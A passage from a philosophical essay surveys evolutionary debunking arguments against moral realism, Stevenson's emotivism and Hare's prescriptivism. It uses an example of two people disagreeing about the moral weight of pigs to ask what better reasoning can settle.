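Enoch looks for a third factor to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. He proposes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them to survive. If survival is good, what helps people survive will often be good too, so our ancestors will often have valued things that really are valuable, without anyone having to perceive a moral fact. Once people had some roughly correct beliefs, they could reason from them to improve the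 others. The match is also less impressive than it first appears, since people make many moral mistakes.

The obvious objection is that "survival is good" is itself a moral belief, and natural selection would have given it to us whether or not it was true. Street compares realists who argue from such beliefs to someone who enters a lottery and insists, without seeing the result, that she has won. *Moral Lottery* (2011) answers that the comparison fails. We should give every ticket the same odds because a chance process decides which one wins, but no chance process decided whether pain is bad. So someone can start out thinking that pain is far more likely to be bad than good. This is a fair reply to Street, although a coherent Caligula can start from the opposite assumption and defend it in the same way.

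Enoch's explanation shows that realism and evolution are compatible, and that our moral beliefs could be reliable if survival is good. But it doesn't give us a way to find out which beliefs are reliable. Eating pigs probably helped our ancestors survive, and so did favouring their own group over others. Tom therefore can't use the third factor to find out whether evolution got his low estimate of pigs right.

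Other realists accept some coincidence. Mogensen compares it to the apparent fine-tuning of the universe, whose physical constants seem to lie in the narrow range that permits life. But we know that the constants permit life because we are alive, and we have no comparable evidence that our moral beliefs are true. Bedke (2014) argues in *No Coincidence?* that on a non-naturalist view, the coincidence would remove whatever justification those beliefs had.

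Hopster (2019) doubts that Street has shown that every form of realism has this problem. The odds that we have hit on the truth depend on which other moral judgements we might have ended up with. They look hopeless if we count every rule anyone could state, including a duty to scream at purple things, but better if we count only the values a social, reasoning animal could plausibly have. Hopster concludes that the challenge may still work against particular realist views.

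Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can escape the Darwinian dilemma whether a certain normative claim is true or false, because one horn is harmless in each case. He concludes that Darwin adds nothing to the doubts realists already had about moral knowledge. Even if he is right, someone who wants to know whether to trust her moral beliefs must still deal with the old doubts.

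### Discounting some intuitions and keeping others

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that evolution discredits many of our moral beliefs, but not all. They propose that we can trust a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if we can't explain it as the product of evolution or some other process that would have produced it whether or not it was true.

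They think the special importance people give to themselves and their children fails the last of these tests. Sidgwick's principle of universal good passes it, in their view, because natural selection would hardly have favoured creatures who cared as much about strangers as about their own offspring.

This reply comes closest to a method for reducing bias. If Tom discovers that he discounts pigs because his ancestors did better by looking after their own kind, he has a reason to trust his estimate less. He can criticise the feeling without relying on it.

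This argument has several weaknesses. Evolution may have given people sympathy for their relatives and friends and a dislike of arbitrary rules, which together could produce a belief in impartiality once people began to argue with strangers. Religion and trade might also have encouraged that belief. Our failure to explain an intuition away is also weak evidence for it, because we are still poor at explaining intuitions. And even if Tom has good reason to distrust his answer of 30, he can't tell from that alone whether to move to 40 or to 90.

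The objection from *Evolution and impartiality* also applies here. The principle of universal good doesn't define what is good for anyone, so if evolution explains the idea that pain is bad so easily that we have to discard it, the principle may have nothing left to apply to.

### General reason and the badness of pain

De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain how we could grasp a principle that did nothing for our ancestors' survival. They argue that evolution gave us a general ability to reason because reasoning helped our ancestors find food and deal with other people. That ability then let us discover things that were of no use to them, such as higher mathematics, and perhaps it let us discover moral truths too. If so, we would have good reason to expect more intelligent beings to discover more of them.

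Street considers a general form of this proposal and asks whether the original ability had any relation to moral truth. If it had none, then our sophisticated capacity to grasp moral truths arose by accident, which she finds as incredible as the human eye arising as a side effect of selection for something else. If the two were related, realists must explain how, and she thinks this leads them back to the claim that evolution selected us for grasping moral truths.

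The comparison with the eye assumes that we need a specialised faculty to grasp moral truths, which defenders of general reason can deny. Noticing that a stranger's pain is like mine, or that a rule makes an arbitrary exception for me, seems to take no ability beyond those we use elsewhere. Astrophysics didn't require a special organ either, but astrophysicists could correct bad starting assumptions by looking through telescopes. Using general reason, I can infer that if my pain is bad, then a similar pain in a stranger is probably bad for her, but I still need grounds for believing that mine is bad.

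Many people would say they know directly that pain is bad. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, drawing on the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, argues that evolution should have made us good judges of our own experiences, and that when we attend to pain we find that it is bad. The post adds that avoiding pain was enough for our ancestors' survival, whether or not they believed the world would be better without it, so evolution doesn't obviously explain that belief.

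Street answers with a second dilemma. If we define pain without mentioning whether the creature minds it, a patient with a broken leg might take a drug that made him enjoy the pain, and it seems odd to insist that the sensation itself still gave him a reason to stop it. If instead a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feels driven to avoid it, the badness of pain depends on the creature's attitude, which Street takes to be a concession to anti-realism.

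The concession seems small to me, because a realist can agree that pain involves minding a sensation and still hold that being in that state is bad for a creature, whatever anyone believes about it. That would give reasoning at least one sound starting point, and perhaps a way to correct some of the others. But Street deliberately limits her discussion to whether a person's pain gives that person a reason to avoid it. Tom may grant that a pig's pain is bad for the pig. He and Maya disagree about how much it should matter to him, and he won't learn that from his own pain.

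### Whether debunking would undermine other knowledge

If we must distrust moral beliefs because evolution shaped them, it may seem that we should distrust our eyesight as well. This version of the charge is weak. An animal that saw a lion where there was none, or missed one that was there, did worse for being wrong, so we can explain why evolution made eyesight fairly accurate. Street's complaint is that we have no such explanation for moral beliefs. (Mathematics is a harder case, as Clarke-Doane's argument about the lions showed.)

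A better version concerns reasons for belief. Scientists think fossils give us reason to believe in evolution, and this is a claim about what people ought to believe. A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes a common response to Street. The response is that if her argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, and that it is absurd to think our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes.

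Street doesn't find it absurd. She has extended her dilemma to reasons for belief. However, in a seminar abstract from Stockholm University, the philosopher Daan Evers argues that neither horn of the extended version is much of a problem for realists. An anti-realist can also say that she uses evidence because she wants accurate beliefs, and that she needs no further fact to justify wanting them.

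Even if the charge succeeded, it would show only that Street's argument proves too much. Experience could still correct beliefs based on evidence. Someone who ignores a forecast of rain gets wet and can learn from it, but if Tom gives pigs too little moral weight, nothing will happen to him that reveals the mistake.

### What anti-realists put in place of moral truth

Street thinks anti-realists avoid her dilemma because they explain what is valuable by what creatures value, rather than the reverse. Creatures began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive. What is valuable for someone then depends on which of her values would withstand scrutiny in light of her other values. Street, a constructivist of this kind, can still say that people make moral mistakes. If Tom's indifference to pigs conflicts with values he holds more deeply, and he would give it up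 on reflection, he is already wrong about pigs.

On this view, intelligence could help Tom find such mistakes, and the evolutionary origin of his values need not worry him, because they were never supposed to match anything independent. The drawback is that more reflection would make a Caligula with coherent but cruel values better at acting on them, and Street can't say that he has missed anything.

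Lukas Gloor, who also defends anti-realism, goes further and questions whether realists have a clear idea of what reasoning is supposed to approach. He criticizes irreducible normativity, the view that some facts about what we have reason to do go beyond our own desires and ideals and cannot be explained in other terms. Parfit held this view and gave the example that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony.

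Gloor asks how the word "reason" could refer to such facts. If we know nothing about which actions they favour, there may be a reason of this kind to clap three times every Friday, and it is hard to see why anyone should care. If we know only the obvious cases, such as avoiding agony, calling these irreducible reasons changes nothing anti-realists would do, since they already want to avoid agony. To be interesting, the facts must also settle disputed questions such as abortion or eating meat. But people extend the word "reason" from easy cases to hard ones in different ways, and Gloor sees nothing that makes one extension correct. "H₂O" is different, because someone who knows a little chemistry can use the formula to work out that ice and steam are water and dry ice is not. Gloor concludes that a realist needs to offer a comparable account of morality, and can't simply say that there is a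 moral truth to discover.

That seems too demanding. People talked about water for thousands of years before they knew its formula. Their word still referred to H₂O, because that was the substance they were in contact with when they drank and washed. A naturalist can say something similar about suffering and cooperation. Non-naturalists find this harder to say, because the moral facts they believe in don't affect anybody. Gloor's argument does seem to be a problem for them, though he allows that he hasn't refuted every version of their view.

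He also thinks that evolutionary arguments do not undermine naturalism, which Street denies. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) gives a reason why naturalism may still disappoint some realists. It agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson that realism about value is easy to secure, in the same sense as realism about other high-level properties, but points out that realists have often also wanted what Gibbard calls "conclusive to-be-doneness", a property that settles what to do.

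Gloor doesn't expect much to change if people give up irreducible reasons. Singer's arguments about animals would still move those who dislike cruelty and don't want to treat others worse merely for belonging to a different group. In the illustration, though, there would no longer be a true answer of 60. Tom could ask what weight he would give to pigs if he knew more about them and had thought harder, and intelligence might help him work that out. Maya could do the same and arrive at a different number, and on Gloor's view perhaps neither would have made a mistake.

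## The argument that moral disputes are settled by changing attitudes

If Tom and Maya know all the facts and have thought hard but still disagree about how much a pig's suffering matters, it is hard to see what they are arguing about. Stevenson answered that each is trying to change what the other favours. He built on ideas that go back to Hume and that Ayer had recently revived.

### Hume and Ayer

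In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that moral judgements can't come from reason alone. He thought morality must affect what people do, since teaching it would otherwise be pointless. But he held that people use reason only to discover what is true and what causes what, and that these discoveries move them to act only if they already want something. Learning that lentils are high in protein, for example, will lead Tom to buy them only if he wants protein. So when a moral judgement moves him to act, something besides reason must be involved, and Hume thought it was feeling.

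Philosophers have challenged both steps. Some think certain beliefs, such as the belief that one has a good reason to act, can motivate people without any prior desire. And if Tom can sincerely judge factory farming wrong yet feel no urge to change what he buys, moral judgements don't always motivate people.

Hume also complained that moral writers describe how things are and then slip, without explanation, into telling readers what they ought to do. Maya can't deduce "we ought to shut down the sheds" from "pigs suffer in closed sheds" alone. She needs a further premise, such as "we ought not to cause suffering for the sake of cheap meat", and Tom can reject it. Hume's point about logic is sound, but it doesn't show that no moral premise is true. Nobody can deduce anything interesting about pigs from premises that have nothing to do with pigs, yet there are facts about pigs.

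Ayer went further in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that a statement is meaningful only if it is a matter of definition or some observation could count for or against it. On his view, "Factory farming is wrong" fails both tests. In his example, telling a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" gives no more information than saying "You stole that money" in a horrified tone. The encyclopedia article *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)* describes Ayer's view as the claim that ethical utterances are disguised commands and exclamations.

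Ayer accepted the surprising consequence that people never really argue about questions of value. When they seem to, they are arguing about facts, in the hope that the other person will feel as they do once he has the facts right. If he has them right and still feels differently because of his upbringing, there is nothing left to argue about, and people resort to abuse.

The weak point is Ayer's test of meaning. It doesn't seem to be true by definition, and no observation counts for or against it, so it appears to fail its own test. Stevenson's version of emotivism relies on the test much less.

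### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Most people would say that Maya and Tom do disagree about a question of value, and Stevenson wanted to explain how they could. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), set out three requirements for an account of the word "good":

- People must be able to disagree sensibly about whether something is good.
- Goodness must have a kind of magnetism, so that anyone who recognises a thing as good becomes more inclined to favour it.
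- Scientific method alone must not be enough to settle what is good.

Stevenson rejected the definition of "good" as "desired by me", which he attributed to Hobbes, because two people could then give opposite verdicts without contradicting each other. If "good" meant "approved by most people", which he took to be roughly Hume's definition, a poll could prove that something was good, and someone could accept the result without caring about it. He thought both definitions went wrong by treating moral judgements as reports, when people mainly use them to influence attitudes. He compared the difference to that between describing a desert and irrigating it.

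This gave him a second kind of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favours something the other opposes, so that they can't both get what they want. Stevenson usually added that neither is content to leave the other's view alone. Two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude, even if they agree about the food and prices. A disagreement *about* attitudes is a disagreement in belief. Two pollsters may argue over whether voters support a tax, for example, while both supporting it themselves.

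Stevenson's main example comes from a 1941 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963). A union representative says that a company's workers ought to be paid more, and the company's representative says they ought not. They probably disagree in belief, perhaps about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. But they also disagree in attitude, since the union favors higher wages and the company opposes them.

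Stevenson thought the disagreement in attitude was the more important of the two, because it determines which facts are relevant and when the argument is over. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this beside the point, and Stevenson agrees, because it won't change anyone's attitude to wages now. If the company comes to favour the rise, the union will stop arguing, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living. But if they agree on every fact either side has raised and the company still opposes the rise, neither will think they have settled anything.

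### Emotive and descriptive meaning

Stevenson's theory of meaning was meant to explain how moral words can influence attitudes. He held that a word's meaning is its tendency, built up over a long history of use, to express certain states of mind in speakers and produce them in hearers. In *Ethics and Language* (1944) he compared this tendency to coffee's power to stimulate, which stays much the same even though its effect depends on how tired the drinker is. A word has descriptive meaning if the states of mind are beliefs or similar states, and emotive meaning if they are attitudes.

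Most words have both descriptive and emotive meaning. Stevenson's example is a man who calls Miss Jones, aged 59, an "old maid". Calling her an "elderly spinster" would have conveyed the same information and offended her less. Similarly, Maya says "factory farm" where a poultry company might say "indoor unit".

Stevenson offered two main patterns for analysing a moral judgement. In the first, "This is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well." The sentence gives a little information, only about the speaker, and serves mainly to urge the listener to approve too. In the second pattern, "This is good" attributes particular qualities to the thing and also praises it. When Maya says that factory farming is wrong, on the first pattern she is saying that she disapproves of it and urging Tom to do the same. On the second, she might be saying that it causes avoidable suffering, and also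 condemning it.

He meant these as rough models, and he criticised the first although he used it heavily. He thought "do so as well" was too blunt, because it suggests a speaker who gives orders and has no intention of reconsidering. He later recognised that the first model also has the odd implication that Maya could help to justify her judgement by proving that she really does disapprove.

### How a reason supports a moral judgement

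Stevenson's account of reasons matters most for the question of intelligence. If someone says "Close the door" and adds "We'll catch cold", the second remark is a reason for closing the door, but it isn't evidence that "Close the door" is true, since an order can't be true. It persuades because the hearer doesn't want a cold. Stevenson thought that reasons support moral judgements in the same way. For him, any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to change someone's attitude counts as a reason. Whether the attitude changes depends on the hearer's psychology, and logic alone doesn't require it to change.

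Logic still matters in moral disputes. Suppose Tom says that confining animals is never wrong, and Maya reminds him that he was furious when a neighbour kept a dog in a crate. On the first pattern, Tom has made a false statement about what he approves of. His beliefs about his own attitudes contradict each other, so he must withdraw either the general claim or his condemnation of the neighbour.

Stevenson used the word "persuasion" for attempts to change attitudes with words but without giving reasons, using tone of voice, metaphor, repetition or a well-chosen emotive word, for example. In his 1937 example, a sympathetic man and a cold one argue about whether a public dole would be good. They might discover every consequence of the dole and still disagree. The sympathetic man could then describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man came to care about them. Stevenson said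 that no rational method could settle such a dispute, but that persuasion of this kind might.

A moving description of hunger may also teach the cold man what it is like to be hungry. If so, the two men didn't agree on all the facts to begin with. It is hard to describe a real case of moral persuasion that adds nothing to the hearer's knowledge.

In the 1941 essay, Stevenson said it was logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, make no mistakes in reasoning and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social position. He declined to say how likely this was.

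### Persuasive definitions

A speaker can also change attitudes by redefining a word. In a 1938 paper, Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant well read and acquainted with the arts, and had become a compliment. One member thought people overrated reading and underrated imagination, so he announced that the *real* meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. He wanted to move the praise attached to the word from one quality to another, not to report how people used it. Stevenson called this a persuasive definition, and warned that the words "real" and "true" are often signs of one.

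Suppose a label describes some pork as humane. Tom takes this to mean that the pigs died quickly, and Maya takes it to mean that they lived outdoors. They check, and find that the pigs died quickly and never went outside. The pork is therefore humane in Tom's sense of the word but not in Maya's, yet they keep arguing, and Maya tells Tom that this isn't what "humane" really means. She says this to get him to stop praising the farm, not to correct his English. Stevenson discusses a case of the same form with the word "just" and concludes that evidence may be wholly incapable of resolving it, although facts might still influence which definition a person accepts.

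Stevenson thought philosophers used definitions to persuade as much as anyone. In the *Republic*, Plato defines justice in the state as each class doing its own work, which Stevenson saw as a plea for a particular class system. He also saw Bentham's definition of justice in terms of utility as a plea for greater democracy. If Stevenson is right, a clever theorist can influence people while seeming only to analyse a concept, and may not notice doing so.

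But some disputes about definitions have better and worse answers. When biologists decided that whales were not fish, their decision reflected real differences between whales and cod. A realist will say that Maya's sense of "humane" may likewise fit what matters about the treatment of animals better than Tom's. Stevenson's examples show that definitions can work as persuasion, but he would need a further argument to show that disputes about justice are only persuasion.

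### Four arguments that moral disagreement is disagreement in attitude

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* distinguishes four arguments for his central claim, that moral disagreement is essentially disagreement in attitude.

**The internalist argument.** Suppose we convince a man that he acted wrongly, and he replies that this makes him keener to do it again. Stevenson says that we wouldn't believe he agreed with us. We would suspect that he was mocking conventional morality, since part of what we wanted was for him to disapprove of what he had done. The argument appeals to what philosophers now call judgement internalism. (Stevenson didn't use the name. Mahon (2005), in *Emotivism and Internalism*, traces the labels "internal" and "external" to an article that W. D. Falk published the year after Stevenson's book.)

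The argument has some force, because the man is hard to understand. But he is an extreme case, since he is drawn to the act *because* it is wrong. Someone who agrees that an act is wrong and feels nothing is less puzzling, and some researchers think people with certain kinds of brain damage are like this. Even if moral judgements always come with some motivation, they might still be beliefs, either because some beliefs motivate people or because rational people want to do what they believe to be right.

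John Stuart Mill wrote that the only proof that something is desirable is that people desire it. If "desirable" means "able to be desired", the claim is obvious. If it means "worth desiring", the claim is controversial, and Stevenson thought this was because people have different attitudes toward changing what others desire. An easy-going person says that whatever people desire is desirable because he is happy to leave their desires as they are, while a stern reformer denies it because he wants to change them.

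This adds little to the internalist argument, as the encyclopedia also observes, because it relies on the same intuition. The reformer may well want to change people's desires, perhaps because he believes they desire worthless things, and the example gives no reason to think this belief couldn't be true.

**The generational argument.** People of different generations and communities often have very different moral views. Stevenson suggested that differences in temperament, social needs and group pressure lead more directly to opposed attitudes than to opposed factual beliefs. This is the weakest of the four arguments, and he conceded that different factual beliefs might explain the pattern just as well. For example, Tom's grandparents may have accepted battery cages because they thought hens felt almost nothing.

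The **unification argument**, drawn from the wage dispute, is that disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the dispute is over. It is the best of the four because it explains a feature of real arguments that Ayer's theory left obscure. When the speakers move from the cost of living to the company's profits, they still seem to be having one argument, and Stevenson can explain this by their disagreement in attitude.

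However, a practical purpose can also shape a discussion of a factual question. Jurors ignore facts that wouldn't change anyone's vote and stop talking once they agree on a verdict, even if they still disagree about some of the evidence. Whether the defendant did it is still a question of fact. The wage dispute is also partly a negotiation. If the company comes to favour the rise only because it fears a strike, the two sides now agree about what to pay but may still disagree about what the workers deserve. Stevenson could say that they still differ in attitude towards paying that much without the threat of a strike. A realist could say that they still disagree about what is fair, and the example doesn't favour either description.

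The arguments make a good case that most moral disputes involve disagreement in attitude, and that theories which ignore it are incomplete. But they don't rule out that people in these disputes also disagree about what is true.

### What intelligence could contribute

If Stevenson is right, the value of better reasoning depends on how people's attitudes are connected to their beliefs.

| Where Tom and Maya stand | What better reasoning can do |
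|---|---|
| Both want pigs to suffer less, but they disagree about whether pigs suffer less outdoors | Find out who is right, which should end the dispute |
| Tom accepts the sheds only because he thinks pigs feel very little | Correct his belief, which should change his attitude as well |
| Tom thinks pigs feel very little, but would accept the sheds anyway | Correct his belief, though the dispute will continue |
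| They agree on every fact, including what each of them cares about, and Tom still accepts the sheds | Nothing more; they can try persuasion, a compromise or a vote |

At the start of an argument, it is hard to tell the second row from the third. Even Tom may not know whether he would still accept the sheds if he changed his mind about what pigs feel. Stevenson therefore thought it useful to proceed as if agreement on the facts would always bring agreement in attitude, since this keeps people looking for mistakes in their beliefs. But he saw no good evidence that the assumption was true. He thought science could bring people to agree about values only to the extent that shared beliefs would cause them to share attitudes.

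Intelligence also helps people make up their own minds. Stevenson treated moral uncertainty as a kind of disagreement with oneself, and later regretted writing so much more about arguments between people. If Maya is torn about whether to eat fish, she can find out what fish feel and work out which of her other concerns are at stake. She should do both better if she is more intelligent.

The other, less welcome advantage is that if a reason is whatever will move the hearer, someone who understands people well can choose the facts that will move them, leave out the rest, and find the most effective words. Stevenson's example of a persuader is a munitions maker who insists that war is good, and who might insist all the more if he found that few people agreed. Greater intelligence would make him more dangerous, and on Stevenson's account it wouldn't bring his view of war any closer to a moral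 truth.

This affects how much we can learn from agreement. Stevenson suggested that people in one community have similar moral attitudes largely because moral judgements spread. One person calls something good, which influences a second person, who then says the same to a third. Intelligent people who read each other's books might come to agree in this way without discovering anything. But a belief can be true however people came to hold it, as with the smokers frightened by a photograph.

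### The charge that Stevenson recommended propaganda

Stevenson emphasized influence so much that some readers have thought he was recommending propaganda. Yale denied him tenure, apparently because *Ethics and Language* allowed that some moral disputes have no rational solution, a disturbing idea during the Second World War. The philosopher Brand Blanshard wrote in 1949 that such a view would be an international disaster if it were generally accepted.

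But Stevenson was trying to explain how moral language works, and a reader who has learned to spot persuasive definitions is harder to manipulate. In discussing the munitions maker, Stevenson wrote that he was describing this kind of influence, not showing the good way to use the word "good", and that on another occasion he would be willing to join in condemning the man. In the 1938 paper, he said that pointing out persuasion doesn't mean condemning it, and that not all persuasion resembles a mob orator's. He also insisted on distinguishing persuasion from rational demonstration.

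Stevenson's definition of a reason can lead to the same mistake. His colleague Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. On Stevenson's definition, the threat to his membership is a reason, yet it obviously has no bearing on whether socialised medicine is right. According to the revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson replied that calling a reason irrelevant means saying that it ought not to influence the man. That is itself a moral judgement. Stevenson was willing to make such judgements, but his theory was about what people do when they argue.

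This is a fair answer to the charge of recommending bad reasons. But it does not explain what makes some reasons better than others, which many readers expect from a theory of moral argument. According to *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, emotivism flourished in the 1940s and 1950s before other theories largely replaced it, especially that of R. M. Hare, who gave logic a larger role in moral argument.

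Stevenson wrote in 1937 that there was no reason to scorn persuasion, because our personalities grow through contact with other people's feelings. In *Ethics and Language*, he urged people who cared about altruism to fight for it with the words "right" and "wrong", since their opponents would certainly use those words. He also urged them to support it with clear-minded reasons.

### A recent version

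In his blog post *Moral arguments*, Ben Kuhn recommends persuasion. He starts from Hume's point that logic can't turn an "is" into an "ought". Moral reasoning therefore needs moral axioms, and he thinks evolution has not given everyone the same ones. When two people's axioms differ, logic gives them no common ground. Yet people do change their moral views, and Kuhn claims that most successful moral arguments, perhaps all, work by non-logical means, such as a beautiful book or a warm feeling. His example is a school friend who took a class on Russian literature and by the end believed in Tolstoy's anarchist pacifism. Kuhn thinks that Tolstoy's art won him over, and that Tolstoy's logic was nothing special.

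Kuhn advises people to make their ethics more appealing instead of browbeating with logic those who start from different axioms. At first this worried him, because people who care about the truth distrust such methods in factual arguments. He decided that they are acceptable in moral arguments, where the truth is fuzzier if it exists at all.

One friend's conversion is not much evidence for a claim about most successful moral arguments, and only experiments could show how common such conversions are. Kuhn may also overestimate how often people lack common ground. Tom already cares about his dog, so Maya can start from something he accepts and reason logically from there.

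Stevenson had no more faith in moral axioms than Kuhn, but he thought reasons played a larger part in changing attitudes. In his view, the emotional force of a moral word usually only started an argument and seldom changed anyone's attitude permanently by itself. He and Kuhn can't both be right about how minds usually change, and the Tolstoy example doesn't show which of them is. Tolstoy's novels are full of battles and deathbeds, so Kuhn's friend may have finished the class with new beliefs about what violence does to people, as well as a taste for Tolstoy's prose.

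## Whether moral arguments can be good or bad if there are no moral facts

Maya could change Tom's mind by showing him evidence about what pigs feel, or by playing sad music over a photograph of a piglet. Even if both worked, most people would say that only the evidence gave him a good reason. Critics have long complained that emotivists can't explain this difference. The philosopher G. J. Warnock, quoted in Satris's *Reasons and Persuasion* (1987), took emotivists to conclude that moral discourse is a matter "not of reasons but of efficacious manipulation".

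In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre applied the complaint to how people treat each other. Kant said we should treat other people as ends and never merely as means. On MacIntyre's reading, Maya treats Tom as an end if she offers him what she takes to be good reasons and lets him judge them, and as a means if she uses whatever influence will work. He argued that if moral talk is only a way of changing attitudes, there is no real difference between the two. One of his examples, according to the reading notes *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), is the bureaucratic manager, who takes the ends for granted and asks only what is efficient.

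MacIntyre also argued from history. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held that people perceive goodness directly, as a simple property that nobody can define. The economist John Maynard Keynes, one of his admirers, later recalled that whoever spoke with the greatest air of certainty won the arguments in their circle (Mahon 2013, *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*). Moore gasped in disbelief, Lytton Strachey kept a grim silence and Lowes Dickinson shrugged. MacIntyre thought they were expressing preferences and mistaking them for discoveries. He also thought it was no coincidence that several founders of emotivism, including Stevenson, had been Moore's pupils.

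Moore's friends believed in moral facts and browbeat one another anyway, so the story doesn't count only against emotivists. An emotivist can also describe manipulation in factual terms. Maya manipulates Tom if she lies to him, hides evidence or exploits a fear that has nothing to do with pigs, and an emotivist can disapprove of all three. Stevenson also thought influence could run both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that a disagreement may give people a chance to exchange aims and benefit from each other's influence.

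Richard Brandt, who devised the example of the man threatened with expulsion from his club, was not satisfied. He argued that if ethics has no objective standard of relevance, we can't say that people swayed by irrelevant considerations are mistaken. Satris replies that Brandt seems to assume people can be wrong only by getting a fact wrong. Stevenson's successors have tried to describe another way of being wrong.

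### Hare on telling people what to do

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with the emotivists that moral judgements don't describe moral facts. But he thought they had confused what a speaker does *in* saying something with what she brings about *by* saying it. A mother who knows that her son always does the opposite of what she asks might say "Keep the window closed" to get him to open it. The meaning of her words depends only on what she told him to do, not on what she got him to do. According to a summary on the blog The Grice Club (2011), Hare argued in 1951 that advice addresses people as free and rational beings, whereas persuasion addresses them as creatures with feelings.

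This distinction matters because logic applies to commands. "Open the window and keep it closed" is inconsistent whatever effect it has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* describes a puzzle this creates, which the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen noticed in 1937–38. Logicians usually define a valid inference as one that cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. Commands are neither true nor false, yet "Keep your promises" and "This is one of your promises" seem to imply "Keep this promise".

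Hare answered, roughly, that one order implies another if nobody could carry out the first without also carrying out the second. This gives some odd results. "Post the letter" would imply "Post the letter or burn it", and "Light the fuse and step back three paces" would imply "Light the fuse", which is dangerous for anyone who forgets to step back. Hare defended the inference about the letter by saying that the original order cancels any suggestion that burning is allowed.

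On his theory, called prescriptivism, a moral judgement is more than an order because it is universalisable. Anyone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about every case that is alike in its general features, whoever is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his main example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Ann owes Ben money, Ben owes Carl money, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. Hare's argument, with names added, goes like this:

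1. Ben says, "I ought to put Ann in prison."
2. This commits him to a principle, such as that creditors should imprison their debtors if that is the only way to recover the money.
3. Ben is Carl's debtor, so the principle implies "Let Carl put me in prison."
4. Ben isn't willing to accept that, so he must withdraw his judgement about Ann.

If Ben had said only "I *will* put Ann in prison", the argument could not have started. It needs only logic, the facts and his own wish to stay out of prison, without anyone telling him a moral fact or working on his feelings.

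Ben can't escape by paying off Carl, because his principle still implies that he should go to prison if he is ever in Ann's position. If Ann has red hair and he doesn't, he also can't escape by inventing a principle about red-haired debtors. That principle mentions no individual, so it is universal in Hare's sense, but Ben must still ask whether he would accept it for a case in which his own hair was red.

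A fanatic can escape this argument, however, because someone who really believes that debtors deserve to suffer may be willing to go to prison himself. Hare at first accepted this, but in *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that a person making a moral judgement must treat everyone's preferences as if they were his own, weighing them only by their strength. The fanatic's ideal is then only one preference among many, and it will usually be outweighed. The result, as *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* describes it, is that anyone who uses moral concepts consistently and knows the facts must end up a utilitarian.

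This would be a problem for Tom. Hare thought that a person could imagine being anything, even a stove or a mountain, though there is no point because neither cares what happens to it. A pig does care, so Tom would have to ask whether he could accept the sheds if he were the pig, and his rule about creatures that can't plan their future wouldn't excuse him.

But Tom might say that he can imagine being a pig and hating the shed, and still not want to close it. Hare replied that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so anyone who supposes "I am that pig" already sides to some extent with what the pig wants. Critics found it implausible that the meanings of "I" and "ought" could commit anyone to utilitarianism. Even if they did, Tom could stop using those words and ask what to do using different ones. Hare himself accepted that people can avoid the demands of morality by declining to make moral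 judgements.

*The Problems with Emotivism* (2000) defends MacIntyre's arguments and notes that he meant them to count against prescriptivism too. Hare's example does answer part of his complaint, because Ben has to change his mind for reasons that he can check for himself. (Hare worried about the case against eating meat, but said that gardening, more than argument, had made him almost a vegetarian.)

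### Consistent attitudes

Hare's idea, leaving aside his theory of "ought", is that attitudes can be consistent or inconsistent. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) develops this for expressivists. Two attitudes are consistent if some possible world would satisfy both. Someone can consistently favour executing murderers and oppose executing people for manslaughter, because a country could do one without the other. But someone who opposes all executions for murder and favours executing Felix for murder has inconsistent attitudes, because no possible world would satisfy both.

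The paper applies this test to the argument that all cruel practices are wrong, factory farming is a cruel practice, and therefore factory farming is wrong. "Cruel" here means only that the practice causes pain or suffering. If Tom disapproves of all cruel practices, agrees that factory farming is cruel and still approves of it, no world can satisfy both his attitudes. Maya can therefore criticise his reasoning without claiming that there are moral facts.

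The paper's examples assume that the factual premise is true. If factory farming were painless, a world could contain it without containing cruelty, so Tom's attitudes would be consistent. But an argument's validity shouldn't depend on whether its premises are true. Expressivists can fix this problem by asking whether any world would both satisfy Tom's attitudes and make his beliefs true. No world would, as long as he believes that factory farming is cruel.

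### The Frege–Geach problem

It is harder to explain arguments in which a moral sentence appears after "if":

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. If stealing is wrong, getting your little brother to steal is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to steal is wrong.

The argument is valid. According to expressivists, someone who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of stealing. But someone who asserts the second doesn't, since a person with no objection to stealing could accept it. If "stealing is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in the first premise and something else in the second. The argument would then fail for the same reason as saying, beside a river, "This is a bank, and if this is a bank it lends money, so it lends money." Peter Geach pressed this objection in the 1960s and credited the underlying point to the logician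 Gottlob Frege.

Ordinary factual sentences also lose their force after "if". Someone who says "If the door is locked, ring the bell" doesn't assert that the door is locked. But we can say that "the door is locked" keeps its content, which the speaker only supposes to be true. Expressivists have to explain what a moral sentence keeps after "if".

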